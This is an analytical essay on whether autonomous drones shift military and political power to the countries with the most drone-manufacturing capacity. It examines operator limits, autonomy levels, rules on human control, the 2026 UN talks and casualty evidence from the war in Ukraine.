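# Autonomous drones, human fighters and manufacturing capacity: does the side that builds more drones gain military and political power?

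## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers on war argue that autonomous drones will shift power to whoever can build the most of them. They reason that once a weapon can find and attack a target without a pilot, an army's strength depends less on how many people will fight for it and more on how many machines its factories can build. The economics writer Noah Smith has defended versions of this argument since 2014. Most of the combat evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies have come to rely heavily on drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

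A drone is a vehicle with no crew on board. Some drones sail or drive, but the ones in this debate mostly fly. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap attack drone that a soldier flies by watching video from its camera. The attack usually destroys the drone. A one-way attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies a long way before destroying itself on its target. Defenders use interceptor drones to destroy other drones in the air.

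### Who or what picks the target

An ordinary FPV drone is remotely piloted, meaning that a person steers it to its target over a radio link or a cable. An enemy can jam the radio link, and the crew has to stay fairly near the front, within reach of enemy fire. Remote piloting also creates an operator limit, because an army can attack with only as many drones at a time as it has trained crews, however many drones it has in store.

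With terminal guidance, a person flies the drone close to a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen, then software flies the last stretch. The software tracks the target much as a phone camera stays focused on a moving face after its owner taps it. Jamming in the final seconds therefore no longer ruins the attack. The news agency AP reported in 2026 that many newer systems in the war can hold on to a target in this way. Each attack still occupies a crew, so the number of operators still limits the number of attacks.

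A lethal autonomous drone selects and attacks targets after launch with no further human action. It is similar to a speed camera. Officials decide beforehand what counts as speeding, and the camera picks out individual cars that no official has looked at.

A drone is autonomous in this sense only if it selects its own targets. A basic Shahed does not, because it flies without a pilot to coordinates that someone entered before launch. That is enough to attack a refinery, which doesn't move. Autonomous selection matters for targets that move or hide, such as soldiers and vehicles, since every attack on them still requires a pilot.

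Sources disagree about how far the Russian and Ukrainian armies have got towards autonomous weapons, so their progress is harder to establish than the definitions suggest. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* dates the capture of the V2U, a Russian drone that selects its own targets, to October 2025. But Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews, reported that no single weapon could yet navigate, detect, select and strike on its own. Part of the disagreement is about how well a machine must do these things to count as autonomous.

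The best-documented case is a strike of 6 July 2026 on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, gives reasons to think no pilot was involved. About six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks on the city found cameras and small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas. The software was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise. According to their reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the software then searched for a target there, such as a propane tank.

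If that is right, the drone did select a target, but its choice was narrow because a person had already chosen the petrol station. The selection was also not very successful. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and the debris killed the three people. The findings come from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war, although *Times* reporters photographed the Nvidia module in two other recovered drones. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the newspaper that the chips were the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, a more careful claim than most headlines made.

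Fully autonomous drones are probably still experimental. Until that summer, according to Meduza, the two armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had not arrived, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. A treaty is unlikely to restrict them before then. United Nations talks among 128 countries ended in November without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reported that the talks will continue until 2028.

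### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Autonomy removes the need for a person per weapon. When software finds and attacks the targets, the operator limit disappears and an army can use as many drones as it has.
2. Cheap drones defeat human fighters and crewed weapons at an acceptable cost.
3. In a long fight, numbers outweigh quality. Such a fight is one of attrition, in which each side tries to destroy the other's people and equipment faster than the other can replace them, and the side with more to spend outlasts a side with better weapons.
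4. Defences do not cancel the advantage. Guns, jammers, nets, lasers and interceptor drones stop many attacks, but not so many, or so cheaply, that attacking with drones ceases to pay.
5. Numbers depend on manufacturing capacity, which is unequal and slow to change. A country's output is the number of drones it actually makes in a given period. Its manufacturing capacity is the output it could reach within a stated time, including the parts and materials.

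The argument that manufacturing capacity brings power depends on every one of these conditions. Autonomy comes first because an army with a million drones in store and crews for only ten thousand gains little from a second million. If numbers did not outweigh quality, or if the war were short, the stock and skill each side had on the first day might decide the outcome before factories could increase output. If every country could set up drone production in a few months, drones might transform the fighting but leave the balance of power between states roughly unchanged.

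Two of the premises are claims about cost, and Smith supports them with figures from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law. Azhnyuk says an FPV drone costs about $500 and a tank perhaps $5 million. Most drones miss or fail, so these prices alone do not show how much it costs to destroy a tank. But an attacker who used up a hundred drones on one tank would still have spent only one per cent of the tank's price.

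Azhnyuk's case against lasers is weaker. He describes a $3 million laser that needs about three seconds per drone, and points out that the same money buys 6,000 FPV drones. But the laser can fire again the next day if it survives, while each drone is used only once. The firing time is a stronger objection, because the laser would need half an hour to shoot down 600 drones that arrived together, and the rest would keep attacking in the meantime. Azhnyuk sells autonomy software for drones, so he has a commercial interest in these comparisons.

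Smith adds a slower trend as a reason to expect machines to displace soldiers. A soldier's cost rises with the person's potential lifetime earnings and the value society places on a life, both of which increase as economies grow, while drones have been getting cheaper.

### What is supposed to follow

The first conclusion is that power between states should shift towards the countries with the most manufacturing capacity, currently China above all, and away from countries that rely on large or well-trained armies but have little industry.

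If the argument is right, armed groups, meaning organised fighting forces that are not a state's military, will also become weaker relative to the states they fight. These groups have relied on willing recruits and cheap rifles, and those without factories will be at a disadvantage if manufacturing comes to matter more than recruits.

Within a country, rulers who can use machines to exert force need fewer people willing to fight for them, so they have less reason to care what the population wants, which was Smith's original worry.

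Some of these conclusions could be true even if others are false. A ruler facing unarmed crowds does not need to out-produce anyone and could import enough drones, so the conclusion about citizens hardly depends on premise 5 as it applies between states. The conclusion about armed groups is the most open to objection of the three, because the low price that makes drones useful to governments also lets everyone else buy them. Hammes (2016), in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, started from cheap robotics and AI and concluded the opposite, that capabilities were spreading to ever smaller political entities and even to individuals. *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping*, an online essay, argues that the balance of power is swinging decisively to NATO's adversaries and cites the US Navy's struggle against the low-cost drones of the Houthis, a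 Yemeni armed group. That example supports Hammes's conclusion at least as strongly. The two sides disagree about whether a few thousand drones are enough to resist a state or whether it takes millions.

### How the argument developed

Smith first made the case in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*, an essay for the online magazine Quartz. He has since mistakenly dated it to 2013. The version on his blog, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, is dated 11 March 2014, and the magazine First Things published a reply, *The New Gunpowder*, on 17 March 2014.

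The essay is speculative history. Smith argued that from around 1400 a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could kill a mounted nobleman who had trained all his life, and that for centuries afterwards military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. He predicted that this dependence would end when autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry at any scale. He acknowledged that the drones of 2014 were remote-control weapons and expected the change within "the next couple of decades". The essay's conclusions were about citizens and guerrillas, and it contained almost nothing about factories or rivalry between states. The conclusion about industrial powers came more than a decade later.

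In a later essay, which the web page *Military Technology* reproduces in part, Smith wrote that he had watched his vision come true when Azerbaijan used drones to crush the Armenian army in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. The war is decent evidence that cheap drones can beat crewed weapons, but Azerbaijan bought its drones from Turkey and Israel, so it is no evidence that the winner has to be the manufacturer.

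Smith brought production into the argument in November 2025 with *The future of war is the future of society*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion. He wrote that the supply of skilled pilots limits how many drones an army can use at once, that AI was about to remove this limit, and that China could out-produce the rest of the world. He was openly unsure whether manufacturing capacity would decide wars, and he described two possible outcomes but declined to say which was more likely. In one, guns and lasers become so good at shooting down drones that tanks and ships can force their way through, and mobile warfare returns. In the other, missiles continue to destroy anything large, the front freezes, and the only way to win is to "have your economy produce more drones than ...".

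Six months later, in *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* (May 2026), Smith had mostly dropped his hesitation. He called the drone the supreme weapon of the modern battlefield and wrote that China could, if it wished, build a drone force stronger than those of all other countries combined. He also wrote that AI already often selects the targets, a claim that went beyond the evidence then available.

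His most striking example is weaker evidence than his argument needs. In Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia, a team of about ten Ukrainians mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. They won because they knew how to fight with drones and their opponents had not learned to hide from drones, and manufacturing capacity played no part in the result.

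Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus Defence and Space, makes the industrial case to European readers in *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He argues that if machines do most of the fighting, the country that is best at combining AI with robotics and can build the machines in the millions will win. At present he thinks that country is China, whose civilian factories could by one estimate make nearly a billion armed drones a year. He also argues that shrinking populations give governments a reason to want such a force. China expects to have 250 million fewer people by 2050, and Germany can barely find volunteers for the 260,000 soldiers it has promised NATO. Urbanski qualifies his argument by noting that the machines also have to work in a real war, that the United States still leads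 in autonomy software, and that China's army has not fought a war since 1979.

### The strong version and the weak version

Readers can take either of two claims from these essays. The strong version is that when both sides use drones and the war is long, the side that can make more drones wins, while skill, terrain, allies and morale affect only how long this takes and how heavy the losses are. The weak version is that manufacturing capacity is one important factor among several, and that autonomous drones have made it more important than it used to be. Without the claim that drones have made capacity more important, the weak version would be a truism, since factories mattered a great deal in the Second World War too.

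Smith's essay of May 2026 comes closest to the strong version, though he expects Russia to give the United States "a rude surprise" because of Russia's experience rather than its manufacturing capacity. Urbanski starts with the strong version and ends closer to the weak one. The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, predicts that the side that gains the greater advantage in autonomous systems will have the upper hand, but a side could gain that advantage through better software without building more drones.

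Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, is more sceptical than any of them. Mandle argues that drones so far are an evolution within a longer revolution in information technology, that they have not made conventional forces obsolete, and that anything more revolutionary may depend on full autonomy. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 1, which has the least combat evidence.

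The strong and weak versions of the argument lead to different predictions when the side with less manufacturing capacity has better software, better crews or a faster way of changing its designs. Ukraine is at least a possible example, since by Urbanski's account it has learned to produce new drone designs in weeks. If the strong version is right, such a side still loses if the war goes on long enough, but if the weak version is right, it can hold out and might win.

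## How many people a drone force needs

Premise 1 depends on whether software can do the work of the soldiers who now fly FPV drones. In Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, an April 2026 podcast interview guest-hosted by Smith, Azhnyuk said a pilot needs a couple of months' training and then spends about 30 minutes flying each drone to its target. The pilot can't fly anything else during that time, and if the drone misses, the army loses the pilot's time as well as the drone.

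The crew is also in danger. Azhnyuk says crews usually launch from about 10 kilometres behind the front line, and that an ordinary FPV drone now hits targets 30 to 40 kilometres away. If Russian drones have a similar range, crews on both sides work well within reach of enemy drones. An army can replace a $500 drone the same day, but replacing a pilot takes months, and the new pilot lacks the old one's experience.

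The radio link can fail even when nobody is jamming it. The pilot loses the signal when the drone drops behind a hill, a wood or the horizon, and may see nothing for the last 20 to 60 metres. A fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone prevents both jamming and this loss of signal. By Azhnyuk's figures, 20 kilometres of cable adds about three kilograms, and the price rose from $4 to $32 a kilometre in early 2026 because data centres were buying the same fibre. At that price the cable costs $640, more than the drone. The cable also does not reduce the number of pilots needed.

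### The operator limit in numbers

The number of attacks an army can make in a day is the smaller of two quantities:

attacks per day = min(drones supplied per day, crews × flights per crew per day)

Suppose an army receives 5,000 drones a day and has 300 crews that each fly ten a day. It makes 3,000 attacks a day, and the other 2,000 drones go into storage. Doubling factory output would add no attacks. Doubling the number of crews would raise attacks to 5,000 a day, and factory output would then be the limit.

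The table applies the rule to larger forces, assuming ten flights per crew per day. The two Ukrainian figures come from Azhnyuk, and the figure of a billion is close to the estimate Urbanski cites for China's civilian factories.

| FPV drones supplied per year | Drones per day | Crews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million (Ukraine's output in 2025) | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 7 million (Ukraine's target for 2026) | 19,200 | 1,920 |
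| 10 million | 27,400 | 2,740 |
| 1 billion | 2.74 million | 274,000 |

Ten flights a day is probably a high estimate, because it means five hours in the air, not counting the time the crew spends preparing drones, waiting for targets and moving to avoid enemy fire. At five flights a day, every number in the last column doubles.

The daily totals are uncertain too. Smith wrote in Noahpinion that Ukraine had increased its use of FPV drones from a few thousand a day to around 60,000, which would take 6,000 crews. But 60,000 a day is 22 million a year, three times Ukraine's production target for 2026. Unless output has far exceeded that target, 60,000 is very unlikely to be a normal day's use of FPV drones. Smith's figure may be for an exceptional day or include other kinds of drone.

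The number of crews needed rises in proportion to the number of drones, so the need for operators limits the largest producers most. Almost any army at war could find 2,740 crews, but finding 274,000 would be much harder. Even with only two people per crew, that would take 548,000 people, more than a quarter of the roughly two million in China's armed forces. If pilot training takes two months, a country would need about 46,000 training places, filled all year round, to train 274,000 pilots in a year, one for each crew. It would need more places to replace the pilots it lost.

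That is a heavy burden, but China, with 1.4 billion people, could probably bear it in a long war. So if premise 1 were false, China would have a harder time turning its factories into military power, but it would not lose its whole advantage. Autonomy would make a bigger difference to a country with plenty of industry and few volunteers, such as Germany.

The number of pilots limits an army more when it wants to launch all its drones at once. Since each pilot flies one drone at a time, 2,740 crews can have at most 2,740 drones in the air, even though they can launch the full day's supply of 27,400 over the course of the day. To send all 27,400 together and overwhelm the enemy's defences, the army would need 27,400 pilots. Autonomy would help a country with Ukraine's level of output make this kind of attack, because it would not need a pilot for every drone.

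Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher, argued in an online debate about American drone production that tanks and artillery are useful only with soldiers to operate them, so an army with a fixed number of soldiers has to improve the quality of its weapons. But an army can use a huge number of drones per soldier, according to Kwa, if AI flies them or if each attack uses one up. The second condition already holds. A crew that flies ten drones a day uses 3,650 a year, while a tank crew may keep the same tank for months. But a crew working at full capacity can't use any more drones, and only AI piloting would remove that limit.

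### What the software can do in late 2026

Azhnyuk divides drone autonomy into five levels, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The right-hand column below is based on the assumption that a drone at each level can also do everything at the earlier levels.

| Level | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Terminal guidance | Flies roughly the last 500 metres | Flies the drone to the target and marks it |
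| 2. Bombing | Handles the release of a bomb | Flies the drone and chooses the target |
| 3. Target detection and engagement decision | Finds a target and decides to attack it | Flies the drone to the area |
| 4. Navigation | Flies to the area without a pilot | Chooses the area and gets the drone into the air |
| 5. Take-off and landing | Handles the whole flight | Chooses the area and prepares the drone |

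Most of the moral argument is about level 3, because that is where a drone starts to choose its own victims. Level 3 does little to ease the operator limit, since somebody still has to spend most of the half hour flying the drone to the area. The pilot becomes unnecessary only when the drone also has level 4. A weapon can also have level 4 without level 3, as a basic Shahed does.

Armies already use terminal guidance widely, but the best figures for its effect come from a company that sells it. Azhnyuk says that one Ukrainian soldier, call sign Grom, raised his success rate from 20 to 71 per cent with the first level alone. Azhnyuk doesn't give the number of flights or break the results down by target, and he says "success" could mean damaging or destroying anything from a single infantryman to a radio dish. Grom's results may also be unusually good, since a company has reason to publicise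 its most successful customers.

But if the figures are roughly right, a thousand flights that used to produce 200 hits would now produce 710. Every flight would still need a pilot, but the army would get about 3.5 times as many hits from the same number of pilots and drones. A side with this software and one million drones would score about as many hits as a side with 3.5 million drones and no software, which weakens the case that factories decide wars. This advantage would last only until the other side had the software too.

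Azhnyuk's claims for full autonomy are much less believable. He says it makes an FPV drone 10,000 times more capable, a figure he gets by multiplying three gains. A hundred times as many people could use the drone, because they would need no training. Missions would succeed ten times as often. Each drone would be ten times as useful, because it could drop bombs and return instead of destroying itself.

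The second number is impossible, given his own evidence. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a pilot who starts at 20 per cent can improve at most fivefold, and one who already has terminal guidance and succeeds 71 per cent of the time can improve by a factor of 1.4 at most. The first number measures how many people could use a drone, not how much damage the drones do. If an army already has enough crews to fly every drone it receives, having a hundred times more potential users does not increase the damage. The gain from reuse is more plausible, though it depends on the drone surviving ten trips.

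There is less evidence from people who don't sell drones. *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, a CSIS podcast episode about Bondar's research, discusses one report's claim that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous uncrewed system in combat. This goes further than Bondar's comment to *The New York Times* that Russia is experimenting, though an army can field a few weapons as an experiment. The claim and the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia together make it likely that drones able to both navigate and select targets have flown in combat. Neither source shows that these drones fly in large numbers or hit their intended targets.

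The ability of one person to direct many drones would matter most for the size of an army, but it is the least developed. The word "swarm" causes confusion here. In a true swarm, people only set the goal, and the drones communicate and divide up the work themselves. The head of Swarmer, which makes software for groups of drones, uses this definition and told The Vertical Space, an aviation podcast, that "swarming is not switching the one operator between many drones". An operator who gives each drone its own instructions will run out of attention after a handful.

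Smith, who is more enthusiastic than most, wrote in May that AI had not yet directed large numbers of drones together, though he expected it to do so very soon. If AI let one crew supervise a hundred drones at a time, a billion drones a year would need 2,740 crews, the same number that ten million a year need today.

It is hard to say how soon an army could do this on a large scale. Azhnyuk said in April that full autonomy was "happening as we speak", but also that at every level his company had found a very wide gap between a prototype and a product ready to be made in the millions. The software has to cope with snow, darkness, forests and targets behind buildings, and each added ability brings more situations in which it can fail. He compared the problem to self-driving cars, which engineers promised years before anyone could ride in one. Azhnyuk has a commercial reason to make the last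 steps sound easy, so his caution is more credible than his multipliers. He also said that AI coding tools might speed up progress more than people can imagine.

### The people who remain

In the fully autonomous mission that Azhnyuk describes, a soldier marks an area on a smartphone and tells the drone to attack the enemy there. The drone flies out, finds a target, bombs it, checks the damage and comes back. The soldier can then pick up the drone and watch the video.

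Before the soldier touches the phone, people have to drive the drone and its batteries to the front, charge the batteries and attach the bomb. If the drone comes back damaged, somebody has to repair it.

At present, a separate team usually finds the target with a reconnaissance drone, directs the FPV crew to it and confirms the hit. Azhnyuk says that the small Mavic quadcopters both armies use for this stay up for no more than 30 minutes, so units fly them in rotation. Watching one spot continuously therefore takes at least 48 flights a day. Software could take over the flying and much of the watching, but analysts would still have to work out what the pictures mean for the next day's fighting.

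A drone force also needs engineers. Azhnyuk's list of what an autonomous force needs includes simulators, data-collection systems and ways of getting new software onto the drones, and his companies also run a school for soldiers. This work takes more people when the force uses more types of drone or the enemy adapts faster. The number of drones matters much less, so an army that doubles its order for an existing model does not need twice as many programmers.

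Autonomous drones still have to be launched. Suppose that two people can prepare and launch one every ten minutes and work ten hours a day, so that they launch 60 drones a day. An army with a billion drones a year would then need about 46,000 teams, or 91,000 people, compared with 548,000 in the two-person crews of the piloted force. On these assumptions, autonomy cuts the front-line workforce to a sixth, which is a large saving but far less than a hundredfold. To reduce it further, the army would have to automate launching as well. Azhnyuk mentions drone carriers and "nests" as one way to do this.

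So premise 1 is true only in a limited sense. Autonomy can remove the need for a pilot per drone, but the force is then limited by how many drones it can launch, and it still needs drivers, repairers and analysts. Azhnyuk thinks that, for a good while yet, it will also need infantry to hold ground. There would be fewer people in such a force, but they could still refuse orders.

### Is human judgement worth more or less?

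In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war, which is the opposite of the usual argument. In their account, AI makes prediction easier, and prediction includes estimating whether a shape in a picture is a tank. But a decision also requires data, and judgement about what matters and how bad each possible mistake would be. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable, much as cheaper cars increase the demand for petrol.

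Software might estimate a 70 per cent chance that a van is carrying ammunition. Whether that is high enough to justify an attack depends on who might be inside if the estimate is wrong, what is parked next to the van and how badly the army needs to stop the ammunition. Better image recognition could raise the estimate to 90 per cent, but somebody would still have to decide whether that was enough.

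This is a good argument about the value of judgement, but premise 1 is about the number of people. Judgement could become far more valuable while the army needed fewer people to exercise it, just as a company can raise its chief executive's pay without hiring a second one. An officer can make one judgement for a thousand drones by ordering them to attack any armoured vehicle beyond a certain river until noon.

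How much a single order can cover depends on the place. Azhnyuk points out that parts of the Ukrainian front are dead zones with virtually no civilians left, whereas in a counter-terrorist operation the fighters may be among civilians. A simple rule might work tolerably in a dead zone, but it would kill many civilians in a counter-terrorist operation. If the Ukrainian reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia strike is correct, armed drones were sent to look for something to hit at a petrol station in a city, and better recognition software would not have corrected that decision.

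The enemy will also adapt to any rule it can work out, so somebody has to keep changing the orders. Azhnyuk says brigade and corps commanders have taught him how complicated this work is. An operation by a couple of thousand people to retake a piece of land may combine dozens of types of drone with ground troops, reconnaissance, aircraft, tanks and supply.

Goldfarb and Lindsay are therefore probably right that good commanders and analysts will become more valuable. But an autonomous force could manage with far fewer of them than a piloted force needs pilots, so their argument does not show that the supply of operators will keep limiting the size of drone forces. It does count against the strong version of the claim that the side that builds more drones gains power, because a country cannot produce experienced officers by building more factories.

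### Rules on human control

Governments could bring back some or all of the operator limit by law. If a person had to steer every drone to its target, all the crew numbers in the first table would apply again. A rule that a person must approve every target would need far fewer people. Someone who needs a minute to look at a picture and decide could approve 600 targets in ten hours, so about 4,600 people on duty each day could approve the targets for a billion drones a year.

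The more serious problem with such a rule is that the drone would need a radio link to send a picture and receive an answer. That link can be jammed, and avoiding jamming is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous. Approval can also become a formality. Azhnyuk said that the American AI system used to choose targets in Iran goes through the data and lists perhaps a thousand targets for somebody to approve by pressing OK.

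A still weaker rule would count the order to launch as human control, which is roughly Azhnyuk's view. He says a person decides at the start, as with artillery, and nobody stops a shell 500 metres from its target to ask again. An important difference is that a gunner chooses the point at which the shell is aimed, while a commander who launches an autonomous drone may know only the area and the kind of target. Such a law would not require more operators than the software already does.

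A UN review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, ended in November without a negotiating mandate. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the member states instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The states will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted.

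The main dispute was over wording. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Russia had also blocked the agenda on the first day. It argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Israel was also among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

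Most countries wanted more than this. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The committee chair, Peru's ambassador, proposed giving negotiators fifteen days a year to finish a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries had asked for a faster schedule, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027.

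None of these majorities could force a decision, because the convention works by consensus. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. The Red Cross has the better case, because the countries that objected this year can still veto a decision in 2028. The willing states could write a treaty without the objectors, as other governments did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind Russia or the United States.

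An agreement between the United States and China would matter more for the manufacturing argument, because China could build the most drones. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen that same week. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

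Bessent's fuller explanation was looser than those phrases suggest. He said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human involved. A single drone attack on a truck is not a major military action, so it could be autonomous, and a general who personally ordered the launch of 100,000 autonomous drones would also seem to comply. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. On present evidence, the understanding would not change the operator limit.

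Compliance with even a strict, binding rule would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles or look for a reactor, but the difference between a lawful drone and an unlawful one may lie entirely in the software. The same camera and small computer can follow a target that a pilot has marked or search for one without a pilot. Azhnyuk considers it a great strength of drones that an army can improve them overnight with an update. An army could therefore use an update to make a warehouse of lawful drones unlawful the day after an inspection.

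Battlefield evidence would not reliably show whether a person approved a target either. If the Zaporizhzhia drones had carried antennas, their wreckage alone would not have been enough to tell. Governments could agree to record every approval and show the records to inspectors, but the records would reveal how their forces choose targets, and few armies would share that during a war.

Each side would also worry that the other was cheating, and a side that obeyed alone could be defeated. Azhnyuk already reasons this way. He says people should think about the safety of these systems without slowing their development, because a country whose enemy deploys them first has to catch up.

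## What drones have done to human fighters in Ukraine

Premise 2 is that cheap drones defeat human fighters and crewed weapons at an acceptable cost. The war in Ukraine is the best test so far, but people piloted nearly all the drones that have killed soldiers there. The war is therefore good evidence of what cheap piloted drones do to an army, but much weaker evidence about autonomous drones.

### The share of casualties

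By most estimates, drones now cause most casualties, meaning soldiers killed or wounded. According to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the French Institute of International Relations estimated that their share rose from under 10 per cent in 2022 to up to 80 per cent in 2025. The Kyiv Independent gave around 80 per cent in mid-2026, and Army Technology gives 70 to 80 per cent of daily losses on both sides. Kingston (2025) used 70 per cent without naming a source. The highest figure, around 96 per cent of recent Russian casualties, is from Smith in Noahpinion in May 2026, who did not say who made the estimate.

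The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates and armies. The share has risen quickly, so a figure for 2025 should be lower than one for 2026. Smith's figure of 96 per cent covers only Russian losses. According to Forces News' *Ukraine 'can't concentrate' forces due to Russia's precision warfare, expert says*, Russia fires 10,000 to 15,000 shells a day and Ukraine 3,000 to 4,000. Artillery therefore probably causes a larger share of Ukrainian casualties than of Russian ones. An average for both armies would then be below 96 per cent even if Smith is right.

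The method of counting may matter just as much. An FPV drone films its own attack, while a shell can kill someone in a wood without the firing side seeing it. Ukraine's General Staff reported more than 54,000 Russians killed and wounded for October 2026. Delta, the software in which Ukrainian units combine drone video with other battlefield data, had visual confirmation of about 41,000, according to *Russia Is Losing More Troops Than It Recruits*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. If drones caused, say, 39,500 of those, they would account for 96 per cent of the confirmed casualties but only 73 per cent of the General Staff's total. The choice of total could therefore produce almost the whole published range by itself.

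Analysts also have to decide what counts as a drone casualty. Drones find many of the targets that artillery then hits, and bomber drones lay mines (Watling, 2025, *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*). Analysts could count a soldier who steps on one of those mines as either a drone casualty or a mine casualty.

Russian death records provide a check that doesn't depend on Ukrainian video. In November 2026 hackers gave journalists a huge set of these records from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. The news outlet iStories found that blasts and shrapnel caused 92 per cent of the recorded military deaths and gunshots less than 2 per cent, according to Meduza's *Blasts and shrapnel account for 92% of recorded Russian military deaths* (2026). Rifles and machine guns evidently kill very few Russian soldiers. But the records don't distinguish a drone's warhead from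 a shell, a mine or a glide bomb, and they go back to 2022, when drones caused few casualties, so they are compatible with any of the published estimates of drones' share.

The safest estimate is probably that drones have caused about 80 per cent of casualties in the two armies combined since 2025. Smith's figure of 96 per cent may be right for the Russian casualties that Ukraine has on video.

The estimates for equipment are even further apart. RUSI credited short-range drones with 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems, according to *Engines of war*, a reposted article about uncrewed weapons. Mandle (2026) cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, and that most FPV strikes hit vehicles that a mine or missile has already stopped. Both could be true, because RUSI's figure includes damage and covers more kinds of drone. Watling, a RUSI researcher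 who spent time with Ukrainian units in August 2025, reports that Russian crews recover and repair many of the guns that drones hit, so Ukrainian analysts think drones have destroyed about half as many as Ukraine publicly claims.

### The kill zone

Soldiers on both sides call the area that drones patrol the kill zone. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks Herald the Start* (2026) put its depth in May 2026 at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, while Watling estimated that the belt Ukraine had created was about 30 kilometres deep. The danger within it is very uneven. According to Ukrainian army statistics that Watling reviewed, most FPV kills occur within three kilometres of the foremost Ukrainian positions, on either side. Enemy attacks have driven the pilots further back, so their drones cannot reach as far beyond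 the front line. But a truck 20 kilometres from the front still faces enough risk to change how an army moves.

Drones have mainly stopped armies from gathering for an attack in the usual way. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calls this the "mass effect", in which drones find and kill the concentrations of troops that an army needs to take a position. In the first 24 days of August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance found only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023.

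Russian infantry now mostly cross the zone on foot. Watling describes groups of two to five soldiers who hold thermal sheets away from their bodies to hide their heat. Each carries a radio round the neck and a torch hung between the legs to light the ground, while a command post tracks them by drone and directs them. By 2026 the usual group was one to three soldiers, according to the Institute for the Study of War. They try to slip past the Ukrainian positions and gather behind them until there are enough of them to attack.

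The defenders have spread out too. Ukrainian soldiers dig covered positions for two or three people, and in a well-trained section of seven, three watch the sky. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine 2026* reports that some soldiers on both sides stay at the front for up to six months because the journey in or out is dangerous.

Getting the wounded out is just as hard. Most Ukrainian units prefer to evacuate at night on a ground robot, and the journey to a medical post often takes two to three hours from the time the robot arrives. Russia had about three wounded for every soldier killed early in the war, but only 1.3 in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press, which takes the later figure from a Ukrainian government project. That would mean the share of Russian casualties who die rose from 25 to 43 per cent. The outlet says the likely reason is that drones block evacuation.

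With fewer infantry to attack, both armies have gone after the drone crews behind them. Russia systematically hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. Reconnaissance teams are good targets because their radio signals reveal their position and their equipment, which can weigh 1.5 tonnes, keeps them from leaving quickly. By August 2025, Ukraine had begun a campaign to kill the operators of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit. The Institute for the Study of War judges that the campaign had greatly weakened the unit by early 2026.

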